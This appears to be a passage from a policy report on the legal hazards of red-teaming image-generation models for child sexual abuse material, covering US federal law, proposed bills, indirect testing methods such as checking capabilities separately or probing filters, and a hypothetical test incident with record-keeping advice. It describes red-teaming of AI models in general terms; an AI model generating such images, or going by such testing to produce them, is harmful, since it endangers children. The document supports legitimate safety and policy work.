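American law puts testers in much the same danger, and there is no plan to change it. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University says red teams are at a disadvantage because they must obey legal limits that offenders ignore. AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal under federal law, and no federal rule protects people who create it in a test. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its own ban, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

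An October 2026 court ruling is of limited help to red teams that store AI-generated child abuse images. According to Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Anderegg* that the constitution protects the private possession of such images at home, provided they show no real person and never leave the house. A red team, however, works on company servers and shares its findings with colleagues. It also can't easily establish that a generated face doesn't match a real person's, particularly if the model was trained on photographs of real children.

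Pfefferkorn prefers a short, narrow act of Congress that gives companies a safe harbour. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute good-faith testing, as it did for security research in 2022. An executive order would also work. But a later government could withdraw either one, and companies that had relied on it to generate illegal images could then risk prosecution. Separate agreements between the department and each company would take too long.

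Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, to keep offenders from posing as testers. This would exclude most impostors, but also academics and volunteers who might find failures that the company would rather not look for. She told Mithani that some people in Washington see any protection as a favour to big technology companies. The politics may have shifted a little after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, produced sexualised images of people without their consent. In January 2026 Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her argument that the law does not distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which frightens companies away from red-teaming.

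Two bills address related problems. According to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), the PROACTIV AI Data Act would have NIST write a voluntary framework for finding and removing CSAM in training data, and would give companies that follow it some protection from civil lawsuits. The Safe Cloud Storage Act, which passed the Senate in May 2026 according to BillTrack50, would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for the police. Neither bill, as described, would help a tester who tries to get new images out of a model. The storage bill does show that companies take the risk of holding this material seriously, even when they hold it at the request of the police.

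### Testing without making the images

Developers look for indirect evidence instead. Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, reasons that a model able to draw both children and naked adults can probably combine the two. A tester can check for each ability separately without making anything illegal. If the model has both, the developer should assume it can combine them and rely on filters, or retrain the model to remove one of them.

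Removing an ability from a model is hard. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about preliminary work in which her team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as children. The model could still produce images of a child wearing glasses. The experiment used a harmless combination in place of an illegal one, which is a good way to study the problem lawfully. But a safeguard against abuse images may not respond to a child wearing glasses, so the substitute may not test that safeguard.

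A developer can also send forbidden requests to its filters with the image generator switched off. This shows which requests get through, but not what the model would have generated. For more realistic tests, Thorn depends on partners with the authority to store and review CSAM. Its engineers have to wait for those partners to report back when a detection model performs badly. David Rust-Smith, a Thorn engineer, said the organisation would do more red-teaming itself if the law were clearer.

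Few companies describe what they do. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation, but did not explain how. Better reporting would need care, because the numbers are easy to misread. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* notes that a company may find more harmful outputs because it has tested more or got better at detecting them. A company can lawfully keep a record of how many tests it ran, and the number of failures means very little without one.

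### A record that a company must keep and cannot hold

Suppose a San Francisco developer that has signed the EU code is preparing to release an image model in the United States and Europe. A tester named Luis runs 600 prompts to see whether the model will depict violence, and one of the pictures appears to show the sexual abuse of a child.

Luis did not intend to produce the picture, but the company now possesses it. The testing software has saved it in a database, and a backup will run at midnight. Federal law forbids the company to keep the picture. But under the EU code, the company should keep a description of the test and its results for ten years and give the AI Office sample outputs. If someone sues over the model, the company may also have to preserve evidence.

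A narrow federal defence covers people who possess fewer than three such images. They must promptly destroy the images, or report them to the police and give the police access, without letting anyone else see them. Someone with one picture might qualify, but the defence would probably fail if the run had produced 40 or had automatically sent this one to an outside grader.

The first job is to prevent more copies. Luis should not screenshot the picture or attach it to a bug report. He should tell one named person, who blocks access to the record, stops the backup and calls a lawyer with experience in this area. The lawyer can contact the police and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material from online companies.

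Since 2024, the REPORT Act has required online companies that report material to NCMEC to preserve the contents of the report for a year, so that investigators have time to use them. The companies must keep the material in a secure place that few employees can access. It isn't clear whether this duty applies to an image from a company's own test, so the company should get an answer in writing before it keeps or destroys the image.

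The long-term record doesn't need the picture. It can give the model version, the date and the purpose of the test. It can also note that one of 600 prompts produced an apparent abuse image, whom the company told, and whether the fault returned after the repair. For the EU's samples, the company can replace the image with a description and explain why. The prompt is probably lawful to keep, because Luis wrote it to test for violence. That could change in Britain if an engineer saved it as a reliable way to get abuse images, even for a regression test.

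California's SB 53 lets a company redact a document to comply with another law, but requires it to keep the redacted material for five years. Taken literally, this means a company that pasted an illegal picture into a draft and blacked it out for publication would have to keep the picture. Federal criminal law would override the state's requirement, but the company can avoid the conflict by never putting the picture in the document.

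Before the picture is destroyed, someone with legal authority to look at it should record what it shows. Afterwards, nobody can check whether it showed a child or a young-looking adult, and the regulator has to rely on the company's account.
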